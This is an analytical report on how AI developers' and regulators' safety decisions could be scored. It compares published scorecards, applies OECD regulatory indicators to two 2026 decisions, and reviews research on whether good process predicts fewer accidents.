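The gap is widest in governance. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, has a management committee for AI risk, OpenAI has a safety committee on its board, and Anthropic has an executive in charge of its policy. Other industries have long had such arrangements, and nothing obvious prevents one company from adopting all three. In risk analysis, the best provisions combined score only 39%, and the researchers suspect that the necessary methods may not exist yet.

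SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. This conflict of interest makes little difference to the governance result. Without G42, the best provisions in that dimension would add up to about 70% instead of 75%.

The 54% shows only that each provision appears in at least one company's framework, and companies may have included some provisions because they were easy to write. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top scorer is not one of the five companies that the researchers count as leaders in capability. The researchers suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, but also that companies with weaker models may promise more because they face less pressure to act on their promises.

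The study's 34% score is for the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI had published an earlier round of ratings on 65 criteria in July 2025, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported, and it updated its online rankings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### Other scorecards

AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, rates leading companies' efforts to avert catastrophic risks. Like the AI Safety Index, it covers much more than frameworks. It gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI rates the two almost equally. Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025, along with a second site that examined companies' claims about the safety of their models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford University first published in October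 2023 and repeated in May 2024, measures how much developers disclose about their models. The AI Pluralism Index focuses on stakeholder participation.

Some work on frameworks doesn't grade any company. In 2024, before SaferAI's study, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a rubric with seven broad criteria, such as robustness, each graded from A to F, but didn't apply it. Stelling and colleagues see their own study as filling that gap, and they expect that a framework that scores well on their 65 criteria would also score well on the rubric. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what the frameworks have in common, such as a timetable for evaluations and plans for internal and external oversight, but doesn't score them.

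These projects also borrow from one another. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index judge frameworks using indicators and evidence from SaferAI, and their evidence on technical safety research draws on AI Lab Watch. Two scorecards may therefore agree about a company only because they rely on the same material.

### Promises, practices and outcomes

A scorecard can rate what a company has promised in writing, what it has done, or what happened afterwards. The table sorts the AI Safety Index's 37 indicators by their definitions, and the last row covers SaferAI's 65 criteria.

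| Domain | Written promise | Practice carried out | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | None | Tests for dangerous capabilities; methods for drawing out those capabilities; human uplift trials; independent review of tests; outside testing before release; rewards for finding flaws | None |
| Current harms | None | Protection of safeguards against fine-tuning; watermarks; user privacy; military use | Four safety benchmarks; major incidents and the response to them |
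| Safety frameworks | Risk identification; risk analysis; risk treatment; risk governance | None | None |
| Existential safety | Strategy | Internal monitoring and control; safety research; support for outside research | None |
| Governance | Company structure and mandate; openness of whistleblowing policy; quality of whistleblowing policy | Reporting culture and whistleblowing record | None |
| Information sharing | EU code of practice; Seoul commitments; statement on superintelligence | System prompts; behaviour specifications; reports to the G7; reply to the survey; incident reporting; openness about extreme risks; engagement with lawmakers | None |
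| **Total, AI Safety Index** | **11** | **21** | **5** |
| **Total, SaferAI's study** | **65** | **0** | **0** |

A few of these placements are debatable. For example, the indicator on incident reporting covers both what companies promise and what they have done, and under the one on the Seoul commitments, companies get credit for keeping a promise, but that promise was to put further commitments in writing. The outcome column is also weaker than its five entries suggest. Four are benchmark results, which show how a model behaves in a test, and only the indicator on major incidents records harm in the world.

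SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on research papers and system cards (detailed reports on particular models) as well as companies' promises. These documents contain some evidence of what companies do. SaferAI stopped using them because large companies publish far more of them than small ones, and because a paper may describe an experiment that the company never repeated. The change made the comparison fairer, but the scores can no longer show whether a company does what its framework describes.

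Even the indicators of practice rarely concern a specific decision. Research output, watermarking and lobbying are general company activities that managers may or may not consider when they decide whether to launch a model. The six risk assessment indicators come closest because they apply to each company's current flagship model, and so to an actual release. They record what testers did before the decision, but not who objected, who made the final decision, or whether a bad result could have stopped the launch.

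SaferAI has a criterion for whether a company has defined how it makes go/no-go decisions. Ten of the twelve companies scored 50% or more on it, which is among the best results in the study. The criterion accounts for 1.6% of the overall score, and a company earns it by describing the procedure. Six companies, including OpenAI, scored 75%. OpenAI's framework lets its leaders overrule the internal group that advises them on safety, and the index's reviewers want the company to remove that power. Neither scorecard measures how often the leaders use it.

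Alder and Birch would score about the same on these measures. If the two companies published identical frameworks, SaferAI would give them identical scores, even though Birch skipped the outside testing and launched without a filter. The index's reviewers would notice the missing tests, but outside testing is one of six indicators in one of six domains, so with equal weights it counts for 1/36 of the total. If Alder earned an A on it and Birch an F, their overall scores would differ by 0.11 points (4.0 / 36), which is less than the step from a C to a C+. Birch might lose a little more on the safety benchmarks because it had no filter. Yet Birch's launch was five times as likely as Alder's to lead to a serious break-in. No indicator would capture the written objection from Alder's head of security or the chief executive's answer to it.

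OpenAI's reply to the institute's survey comes closest to showing a real decision. It disclosed that its external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", so the testers finished too late to influence the choice to give staff the model. No other company explained how its external tests related to internal use. The index now recommends that OpenAI assess these risks before broad internal use, a criticism the other eight companies avoided by not disclosing the order of their testing and internal use.

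## How can a regulator's safety decisions be scored?

Regulators can get a safety decision wrong by allowing something harmful or by blocking something whose benefits would have justified the risk. Developers can be too cautious as well, but they lose sales when they are, and their investors soon notice. When a regulator blocks a useful product, the people who lose out may never learn that they could have had it.

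### Two kinds of error

Suppose a regulator has to decide whether Alder and Birch may launch their models. Each model would bring the public $60 million in benefits, and a serious break-in would do $3 billion of damage. The expected loss is $30 million for Alder, which has a 1% risk of a break-in, and $150 million for Birch, which has a 5% risk, so the regulator should permit only Alder's launch. The table shows the average results if she faced a hundred such pairs.

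| Policy | Serious break-ins | Benefits | Damage | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit everyone | 6 | $12 billion | $18 billion | −$6 billion |
| Permit only developers like Alder | 1 | $6 billion | $3 billion | +$3 billion |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The regulator who refuses everyone scores best when regulators are judged by accidents. She even scores better than the one who gets every decision right, although her refusals cost the public $3 billion, as much as a serious break-in would. Lawmakers sometimes set deadlines to counter this kind of error, as the United States does for drug reviews.

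The error is easier to see when a regulator removes a product people already use than when it delays a new one. Customers noticed at once when Anthropic switched off its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 after a government order. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request that month, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Most people had never used GPT-5.6, so they were much less likely to miss it.

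### The OECD indicators

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, has the most established measures of how governments regulate. Its Indicators of Regulatory Policy and Governance come from surveys of its members and the European Union, with answers that describe the situation at the end of 2014 and 2017 and at the start of 2021 and 2024. As the OECD (2025) explains in its *Regulatory Policy Outlook*, the surveys examine three practices in detail:

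- **Stakeholder engagement:** whether officials consult the people a planned rule would affect.
- **Regulatory impact assessment:** whether officials work out a rule's likely effects before adopting it.
- **Ex post evaluation:** whether officials go back later to find out what the rule did.

A country's score for each practice gives equal weight to four categories. Systematic adoption covers what the law requires and how often officials do it. Methodology covers how they do it, such as which impacts they assess. Oversight and quality control covers the role of oversight bodies and whether evaluations are public. Transparency includes whether the government publishes its decisions. A country with full marks for everything except oversight would therefore get the same score as one with full marks for everything except transparency.

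The latest survey found that consultation had improved, with more use of digital platforms and longer comment periods. But only 33% of OECD countries give participants direct feedback, according to the OECD's *Simpler, more streamlined and smarter regulations are required* (2025). The *Outlook* warns that people who never hear how their comments influenced a decision become less willing to comment again. Fewer than half of the countries let regulators base enforcement on risk, by inspecting most often where a violation would do the most damage.

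The indicators are a poor fit for AI regulators. They cover rules in all policy areas, so a government that is careful elsewhere could score well even if its AI regulator were careless. They also measure how officials write laws and regulations, whereas many safety decisions about AI concern a single company or model. The 2024 survey added questions on compliance and enforcement, but the answers don't count toward the scores, so a regulator's failure to enforce the conditions it set would not lower its government's score.

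In a paper on the first survey, the OECD (2016) cautioned that composite indicators such as these scores "cannot fully capture the complex realities of the quality, use and impact" of regulatory policy. It recommended in-depth reviews of individual countries as well.

### Grading the analysis behind a rule

Researchers in the United States have graded the analyses behind individual rules, which brings the grading closer to actual decisions. Federal agencies must prepare a regulatory impact analysis for every major rule. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, began grading these analyses in 2009. Its first report card, *The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008*, applied twelve criteria to economically significant rules that agencies had proposed in 2008. The criteria came from the government's instructions to agencies and from earlier scorecards.

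The report card graded how far agencies used an analysis as well as how good it was. An excellent analysis could score low on use, because officials can commission one after they have already made up their minds. Earlier researchers had paid less attention to use. *Evaluating Regulatory Impact Analyses* (Harrington and Morgenstern, 2004) surveyed previous work and found a fair amount that judged the analyses as stand-alone documents, but much less that went further.

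The grades for 2008 to 2013 were low. Ellig (2016) concluded in *Evaluating the Quality and Use of Regulatory Impact Analysis* that agencies often adopted rules that affected several hundred million Americans and cost hundreds of millions of dollars without knowing whether the rules would solve a significant problem or whether an alternative would work better. The grades reflect the reasoning that agencies wrote down, and officials may have known more.

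A good analysis should also make accurate forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (2017) covered 34 outcomes of 24 regulations and found a slight tendency to overestimate both benefits and costs, with some exceptions. Errors in the same direction partly cancel when officials subtract costs from benefits, so the estimate of a rule's net benefits could be more accurate than either estimate alone. The researchers had to estimate what would have happened without each regulation, in some cases by comparing affected places or firms with unaffected ones. That is much harder when a regulator keeps a new AI model off the market everywhere, because there are no users to compare with non-users.

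### What the scores can show about a regulator's effects

A regulator with high process scores and few accidents may still not have prevented any accidents. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote a paper for the OECD in 2012 on evaluating the effects of regulation. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014), his main caution is that results can change for reasons other than procedure, such as the difficulty of the problems a regulator faces, which is the regulator's equivalent of hazard exposure.

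The OECD project to which Coglianese contributed divides regulation into inputs, processes, outputs and outcomes. For an AI regulator, the inputs would include its budget and the number of staff who can test a model. Its processes would include consultation, its outputs would be orders and permits, and the outcomes would be the harms and benefits that followed. Data on each stage can show where a reform stopped working. For example, if a new duty to consult has no effect, the agency may never have received the money to carry it out. The OECD tried the framework in Canada and the Netherlands. It acknowledged that measuring every stage doesn't prove that one stage caused the next.

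A separate article in The Regulatory Review recommends net benefits as the best outcome measure where evaluators can put a monetary value on the effects. Net benefits would reflect both kinds of regulatory error, because they fall when a regulator allows too much harm and when it gives up too much benefit. Applying this measure to AI would be difficult because evaluators would have to put a monetary value on rare disasters and on products that never reached the market.

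The article also ranks the methods for establishing cause. Randomised experiments come first, followed by statistical comparisons and then qualitative methods such as matched case studies, which compare similar cases in detail. AI regulators are few, and they differ in their powers and in the companies they oversee, so matched case studies are probably the best feasible method for now.

### Two AI decisions from 2026

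None of these schemes grades AI regulators or government AI institutes. The OECD grades whole governments, Mercatus graded the analyses behind US federal rules, and the AI Safety Index and SaferAI grade developers. Someone could still apply the OECD's three dimensions to individual decisions about AI, and two decisions from the summer of 2026 show how much of this scoring the public record would support.

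The first is the order that led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had launched the model days earlier, with extra safeguards for public use, alongside Mythos 5, the more powerful model it is built on. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on June 12, the US Commerce Department issued the order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, to get an export licence to use either model, according to an analysis cited in *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (News Anyway, 2026). Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*), including Americans, whom the licence requirement didn't cover.

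The department cited national security. The government said a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic disputed the flaw's severity and called the order disproportionate. On June 26 the company said the government would let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became publicly available again, while Mythos 5 was available only to a vetted set of US organisations.

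The second decision is the European Commission's first use of its enforcement powers under the AI Act. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

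The AI Office started with requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24 as the date of the first ones, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. August 24 seems more likely, because August 29 was a Saturday and Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers.

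One set of requests concerned model safety and security, including outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, though Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen has reportedly confirmed that they include developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or joined the AI Office's informal talks about compliance.

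| OECD dimension | Fable 5 order | AI Office's requests |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder engagement | **Known:** a partner reported the flaw; officials worked with Anthropic during the suspension. **Unclear:** whether they consulted Anthropic or its customers beforehand | **Known:** informal talks with providers; an open letter from researchers and civil society groups. **Unclear:** how much either affected the choice of recipients |
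| Impact assessment | **Known:** the security reason for the order. **Unclear:** how likely officials thought misuse was, and what they expected a suspension to cost | **Known:** the subjects of the requests, and why the second set of companies received them. **Unclear:** how officials chose the recipients of the safety requests |
| Review after adoption | **Known:** partial easing after two weeks and removal after 18 days. **Unclear:** what the department's review found and what Anthropic changed | **Known:** officials can evaluate a model themselves if the answers are insufficient. **Unclear:** how they will judge whether the requests worked |

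The order's reversal is hard to score. In a June 30 letter to Anthropic, Lutnick wrote that officials had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. The word "now" allows two readings. Anthropic may have fixed a dangerous flaw, in which case the order could have been a good decision that achieved its purpose. Or officials may have learned that the flaw was never as serious as they thought, though the order could still have been reasonable on the evidence available on June 12. Outsiders can't tell which reading is right because neither side has described the technical changes.

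How much harm the suspension did is also unsettled. NDTV Profit calls the suspension commercially costly and reports critics' argument that it gave Chinese developers time to catch up. If the order was an error, these are harms of the second kind of error. To grade the impact assessment, a scorer would have to know whether officials weighed such harms before they acted.

The OECD's standard for consultation also needs some adjustment for urgent orders, or even justified ones would score badly. Officials who believe that criminals could exploit a flaw tonight can't wait weeks for comments, as they could when drafting a regulation. A fair score might depend on whether they contacted the developer before issuing the order and how soon afterwards they heard from the people it affected.

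Anyone scoring the Commission would also have to decide how to treat inaction. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July break-in at Hugging Face from a company's blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, as Gao (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that an official had said, before the powers took effect, that the office would maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. SaferAI has the expertise to grade the AI Office, but it co-signed the open letter urging the Commission to act early, so it would be grading an agency it had lobbied.

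### Records that would make scoring possible

Some of the necessary documents already exist. Under the AI Act, every request for information sent to a provider of a general-purpose model must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline. If the Commission published these requests with company names and trade secrets removed, outsiders could check whether it gave clear reasons and followed up on late or incomplete answers. The Commerce Department could also publish its June 12 order and the evaluation Lutnick mentioned, without describing how to get around Fable 5's safeguards.

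For both agencies, the most useful addition would be a dated note, written before each decision, that lists whom officials consulted, how much harm they expected to prevent and what benefits they expected to give up. The date matters because Baron and Hershey's experiments suggest that people judge reasoning differently once they know the outcome. An agency could keep the note confidential for a fixed period and then release it. Refusals and decisions not to investigate would need notes too, because their consequences are the least visible and they would otherwise leave the fewest records.

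The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026). The office could publish how many reports arrive through each channel, how long it takes to answer them and how many lead to an investigation.

Outsiders can already check some government commitments. The EU's member states had until August 2, 2025, to tell the Commission which national office would be the contact point for supervising AI products. By March 2026, only 8 of the 27 had done so, according to a parliamentary briefing that Gao cites.

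## Where process and outcome were both measured, did one predict the other?

All of these developer and regulator scores are based on the assumption that better process leads to better outcomes. Researchers in a few other fields have tested this assumption by measuring both for the same decisions or workplaces. They usually report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Zero means the two measures don't rise or fall together, and a negative correlation between good process and harm means better process tended to go with less harm. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other, so −0.5 corresponds to 25% and −0.2 to 4%.

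### Presidents in crises

In the oldest of these tests, *Decision Making during International Crises*, Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) examined how US presidents handled 19 crises after the Second World War. They checked each case for seven symptoms of defective decision making, such as considering too few alternatives or searching poorly for information. Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected vital US interests and the level of international conflict. Cases with many symptoms tended to end worse on both measures.

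Two years later, Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, re-examined the best documented of the 19 crises, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He found that the researchers' sources looked incomplete in light of new evidence, and he questioned both their conclusions and their criteria for a good process. In *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, an introduction to transcripts of the meetings of ExComm, President Kennedy's group of advisers, Welch and Blight wrote that scholars were only then gaining access to such documents.

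Welch's objection matters for all 19 cases, because if the best documented one had gaps, the other 18 probably had more. Random gaps would usually weaken a correlation by adding noise to the symptom counts. Gaps can create a correlation only if they are biased in one direction, for example if officials leave confusion out of their memoirs when a crisis ended well but mention it when the crisis ended badly.

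The outcome can be uncertain too. After Moscow publicly promised to withdraw its missiles from Cuba, it argued with Washington for weeks about Soviet bombers and on-site inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*. An expert's rating of the outcome could depend on whether she counts those weeks as part of the crisis.

Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, studied 31 foreign policy decisions from 1975 to 1993, whereas the crises that Herek and colleagues studied date from 1945 to 1975. They coded each case from case studies, and 21 foreign policy experts rated the outcomes on the same two questions as in the earlier study, national interests and international conflict. Regression models then related the outcomes to the situation (such as stress and time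 pressure), the structure of the group, and how its members processed information. Group structure and information processing were both significantly related to the outcomes, but the situation hardly mattered.

That last finding counters one of the main objections to the earlier study, that a hard crisis might cause both a bad process and a bad outcome, making the process look harmful even if it wasn't. If stress and lack of time had this effect, they should have been related to both how well officials processed information and the outcomes, but they were barely related to either. Stress and time pressure are only part of what makes a crisis hard, though. A president facing a strong and determined opponent may get a bad outcome however carefully he decides.

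The same two researchers extended the work to 39 cases and nine administrations in their book *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations* (2010). They added leaders' personalities to the analysis and again concluded that the quality of the process affects the outcome. The decision to invade Iraq in 2003 was one of the cases they examined most closely. By 2010, almost anyone judging that decision would have had its aftermath in mind.

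### What the coders already knew

The students in Baron and Hershey's study showed outcome bias even when they knew the exact odds. Coders reading about a real crisis have far more opportunity for this bias, because the record is long and ambiguous. For example, they may have to judge whether officials ignored a warning or weighed it and reasonably set it aside. A coder who knows that the warning came true will be more tempted to conclude that officials ignored it.

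A small bias in coding can produce a large correlation. Suppose that process has no effect on outcomes and that half of all crises end badly. Coders find each of the seven symptoms in 20% of the crises that ended well. In the crises that ended badly, they interpret more of the doubtful passages against the officials and find each symptom 40% of the time. They will then find an average of 1.4 symptoms in the crises that ended well and 2.8 in those that ended badly. If the symptoms occur independently, the correlation between the number of symptoms and failure will be about 0.5. With 19 cases, the threshold for statistical significance is about 0.46, so this correlation would be significant even though it came entirely from the coders' knowledge of how the crises ended.

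In the foreign policy studies, different people rated the process and the outcome, which prevents one person from deliberately matching the two scores. Knowing the outcome can still bias the process ratings, since everyone involved knows how the Cuban missile crisis ended. An expert who has read that a president ignored his advisers may also rate the outcome as worse than she otherwise would.

Hiding the outcome from coders would help, but they would recognise a famous crisis from almost any description. Even a coder who had never heard of the case would be reading accounts by historians and officials who chose what to record after they knew the result. Documents written before the outcome, such as meeting transcripts, avoid both problems, which is another argument for the dated notes proposed above for regulators. Most AI release decisions are also obscure enough that a coder might not know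 what happened next.

The correlations in the foreign policy studies could still be real. Their direction is plausible, and two teams found it in cases from different periods. But hindsight could have inflated them a lot, and nobody can tell how much without recoding the cases from records made at the time.

### Safety climate and injuries

Research on workplaces avoids some of these problems, because a survey carried out in March can't reflect injuries that happen in July. Most of the studies measure safety climate, which is what employees think of their organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices. Safety climate surveys ask workers how managers usually make the decisions that affect them, rather than examining any single decision. For example, they may ask whether managers are committed to safety or fix the problems that workers report.

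*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) is a meta-analysis that collected 53 correlations from earlier studies and sorted them by whether the injuries came before or after the safety climate survey. Earlier reviewers had often treated both kinds as evidence that climate affects injuries, but injuries that came first may have affected what people said about safety.

| Comparison | Pooled correlation | Results pooled | Sample |
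|---|---|---|---|
| A group's safety climate and its later injuries | −0.24 | 11 | 448 groups |
| A group's earlier injuries and its safety climate | −0.29 | 10 | 251 groups |
| One worker's earlier injuries and that worker's opinion of safety | −0.16 | 32 | 16,011 workers |

(The article also gives the first sample as 458.) The groups ranged from work teams to whole organisations. Only one study had compared individual workers' opinions with their later injuries, so the researchers couldn't pool results for that comparison.

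A correlation of −0.24 is weak but useful. If both measures follow a bell curve, then out of two groups chosen at random, the one with the better climate will have fewer later injuries about 58% of the time (½ + arcsin(0.24)/π), compared with 50% by chance. The relationship also varied a lot between studies. After correcting for sampling error and unreliable surveys, the researchers estimated that the true correlation could be between −0.65 and 0.18, depending on the workplace and the measure.

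Correlations between the survey and later injuries were weaker when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. The average period was a little over nine months, and differences in length accounted for 39% of the variation between the 11 results. Managers or equipment may have changed by the time the last injuries happened.

Some questions also predicted injuries better than others. Workers' perceptions of management's commitment to safety had a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries, and this was the only topic for which the range of plausible true correlations excluded zero. Opinions of safety procedures had a correlation of 0.19, so groups with better-rated procedures later had slightly more injuries, but that figure comes from just four results covering 96 groups and could easily be chance. It doesn't show that good procedures are enough if managers don't seem to care about them.

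Beus and colleagues also tested whether climate predicts minor injuries better than serious ones. The observed correlation was −0.24 in studies that included minor injuries and −0.08 in studies that counted only injuries serious enough that US rules require employers to report them. There was less evidence on serious injuries. The second figure comes from only two results covering 50 groups, so the difference between the correlations may mean nothing.

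### Which came first?

The two group correlations in the table are close, and their margins of error overlap widely. Beus and colleagues conclude that climate and injuries affect each other to a similar degree. An earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke found a stronger correlation when the survey preceded the injuries (−0.33) than when it followed them (−0.22), but it mixed results for groups with results for individual workers.

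The newer analysis found a slightly stronger link between safety climate and injuries when the injuries came before the survey, which may be because of the questionnaires. Some surveys ask how dangerous the job is, which measures exposure to hazards rather than how anyone manages them. A roofer can truthfully answer that her work is dangerous even if her employer manages safety very well. Such questions correlate strongly with injuries, so they make safety climate look more closely related to injuries than it is. On average, 28% of the questions were off topic in studies where the injuries came first, compared with 4% where the survey came first.

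Putting the survey first doesn't settle the question of cause either. Suppose workers' opinions only reflect last year's injuries and have no effect on anything. Places with many injuries one year tend to have many the next, so the survey will still predict. Write *C* for the climate score, *I*₁ for injuries in the year before the survey and *I*₂ for injuries in the year after it. If opinions carry no information beyond the earlier injuries, then

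*r*(*C*, *I*₂) = *r*(*C*, *I*₁) × *r*(*I*₁, *I*₂)

where *r* is the correlation between the two measures in brackets. If opinions have a correlation of −0.4 with last year's injuries, and injuries in the two years have a correlation of 0.6, the survey will have a correlation of −0.24 with next year's injuries. That is exactly the figure in the meta-analysis, and in this example the survey would add nothing to a count of last year's injuries.

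The real figures make this explanation somewhat less likely. For the observed −0.29 to produce −0.24, injuries in successive years would need a correlation of about 0.83. That seems high for small groups, where injury counts vary by chance from year to year.

But a steady difference in hazard between sites could produce the same pattern even if last year's injuries had no effect. Workers at a site with dangerous equipment may rate its safety poorly, and the equipment will injure people both before and after the survey. The correlations in both directions would then be about equal, as they are here, and the same would be true if some sites had more careful managers year after year. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to follow the same groups for long enough to see whether a change in process comes before a change in harm.

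*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) describes a less encouraging study, in which Neal and Griffin followed work groups over five years. Safety climate predicted how motivated people were to work safely, which influenced how safely they behaved, and safe behaviour predicted accidents in the following year. Climate itself didn't predict the accidents, and Neal and Griffin thought this was because it was too far back in the chain of causes.

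An outsider who can't get an organisation's accident records might learn a lot from a survey, even if the answers only reflect past accidents. She would learn much less if the records were public.

### Sixty-two chemical sites

Injury figures misled BP's managers at Texas City, so studies of fires, leaks and spills are closer to the question. In *Leading and lagging*, Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010) surveyed 7,728 employees at 62 sites of a multinational company that handles hazardous chemicals. They asked how much employees agreed with 12 statements about process safety, then compared each site's average answers with its incidents in the year before and the year after the survey. All the sites used the same definition of an incident because they belonged to one company.

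The correlations were generally about equally strong in both directions. Sites where workers agreed that problems were "promptly corrected" had fewer small fires and explosions in the following year (−0.34) and fewer moderate spills and releases (−0.29). Good housekeeping had correlations of −0.44 and −0.42 with the same two outcomes. Leaks and faults are easier to see on a tidy site, and tidiness probably also indicates how much attention managers pay to small things.

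The statement closest to what AI scorecards measure was that site managers focus on process safety in audits, self-assessments and inspections. Its correlations with each type of incident were between −0.05 and 0.07, so it did not predict any of them. Hopkins ranked measures of safety activity last, so this result would probably not have surprised him.

Payne and colleagues suggest that some statements failed because nearly every site did well on them, leaving too little variation between sites. That could explain why the statement about stopping to assess hazards before a job failed, since sites differed little on it. It doesn't explain why the statement about audits failed, because sites differed more on audits than on housekeeping or prompt correction.

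The significant correlations also need some caution. The study compared 12 statements with 24 counts of incidents (three types, four levels of severity, before and after), which gives 288 correlations. Chance alone would make about 14 of them significant at the usual 5% threshold, and 15 were. But chance would have produced about as many positive correlations as negative ones, and all 15 were negative. Fourteen of them involved housekeeping or prompt correction. These two results may well be real, but data from a second company would test them better than more analysis of data from the first.

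The comparison also used the number of incidents at each site, with no reported adjustment for the site's size or how dangerous its processes were. Near misses involving spills and releases averaged seven per site in the year before the survey, with a standard deviation of 37, so a few sites must have had very many. If those were the biggest plants, their counts are weak evidence of how well they were managed. The most severe category of incident was too rare to analyse.

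### Leaks and close calls off Norway

An oil or gas leak on an offshore platform is a good example of a precursor event, because it can lead to an explosion. *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (Kongsvik et al., 2011) compared survey answers from 2,188 employees with leaks on 28 installations run by one oil and gas company. Installations with worse safety climates had more leaks over the next 12 months. The climate score also explained more of the variation in leaks than technical indicators did, even though equipment measurements might seem the more obvious predictor.

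The climate score was also related to leaks in the previous 12 months, so, as in the other studies, employees' answers may reflect past leaks rather than predict later ones. The study is also small. With 28 installations, a simple correlation has to be about 0.37 or stronger to reach significance, well above the average in the injury studies. Small studies that find a significant relationship tend to overstate it because they would have missed a weaker one.

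In *Safety climate as an indicator for major accident risk*, Kvalheim, Antonsen and Haugen (2016) asked whether survey results would have warned managers of individual installations before three major close calls in the Norwegian offshore industry. Only one of the three installations had scored below the industry average a year earlier. The trends over time were so small that managers might not have acted on them.

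Three close calls are too few to show that the surveys are useless. Suppose installations with below-average scores are twice as likely as the others to have a close call, and half of all installations are below average. Each close call then has a two-thirds chance of happening at a low-scoring installation. The chance that exactly one of three would happen at such an installation is 22%, compared with 38% if the scores meant nothing, so the result favours the sceptics by less than two to one.

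The same example shows why even a valid score would be hard for one manager to use. If 2% of installations have a major close call each year, the risk would be about 2.7% for low scorers and 1.3% for high scorers. That difference would help a regulator decide where to send inspectors first, but the manager of a low-scoring installation would learn that it will probably get through the year without a major close call, as almost all do.

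### Nuclear plants

The most complete of these tests covers nearly the whole US nuclear power industry. Two of its three researchers worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the third for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's safety body. In the summer of 2010, they surveyed about 100 randomly chosen people at each of 63 sites and got usable answers from 2,876. They compared the average scores with 11 measures of performance in 2010 and 2011.

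One of the survey's nine topics was decision making. It had five questions, such as whether decisions at the site reflected a conservative approach to nuclear safety. These questions come closer to a direct rating of safety decisions than anything else in these workplace studies. The table gives the correlations, with asterisks marking the statistically significant ones.

| Measure of performance (higher is worse) | Whole survey, 2010 | Whole survey, 2011 | Decision-making questions, 2011 |
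|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* | −0.30* |
| Safety concerns that staff took to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* | −0.33* |
| Inspection findings that point to wider weaknesses | −0.39* | −0.20 | −0.21 |
| Those findings that concern human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Those findings that concern finding and fixing problems | −0.37* | −0.27* | −0.29* |
| Recurring weaknesses where the NRC doubts the plant's progress | −0.23 | −0.26* | −0.32* |
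| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* | −0.32* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* | −0.40* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 | −0.20 |
| Power production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* | −0.33* |
| Workplace accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 | −0.28* |

The whole survey's average correlation with outcomes was about the same in 2011 (−0.27) as in 2010 (−0.26). For workplace accidents and lost production, the correlation was close to zero in 2010 and appeared only in 2011. If employees had just been reporting trouble they had already seen, the correlation should have been stronger in 2010. With 63 sites, chance could explain a difference of this size for any single measure, but the overall pattern is the best evidence in these studies that such a survey can be a leading measure.

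The decision-making questions were significantly related to eight of the 11 measures in 2011, and the whole survey was related to seven. But scores for decision making and for the whole survey had a correlation of 0.96, and sites that did well on one topic nearly always did well on the rest. This makes it impossible to tell whether good decisions made the difference or whether employees at well-run plants gave high marks to everything.

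Individual topics were also less dependable than the overall score. Training quality had the strongest correlation of any topic with emergency shutdowns in 2010, at −0.46, but its correlation with shutdowns in 2011 was only −0.09.

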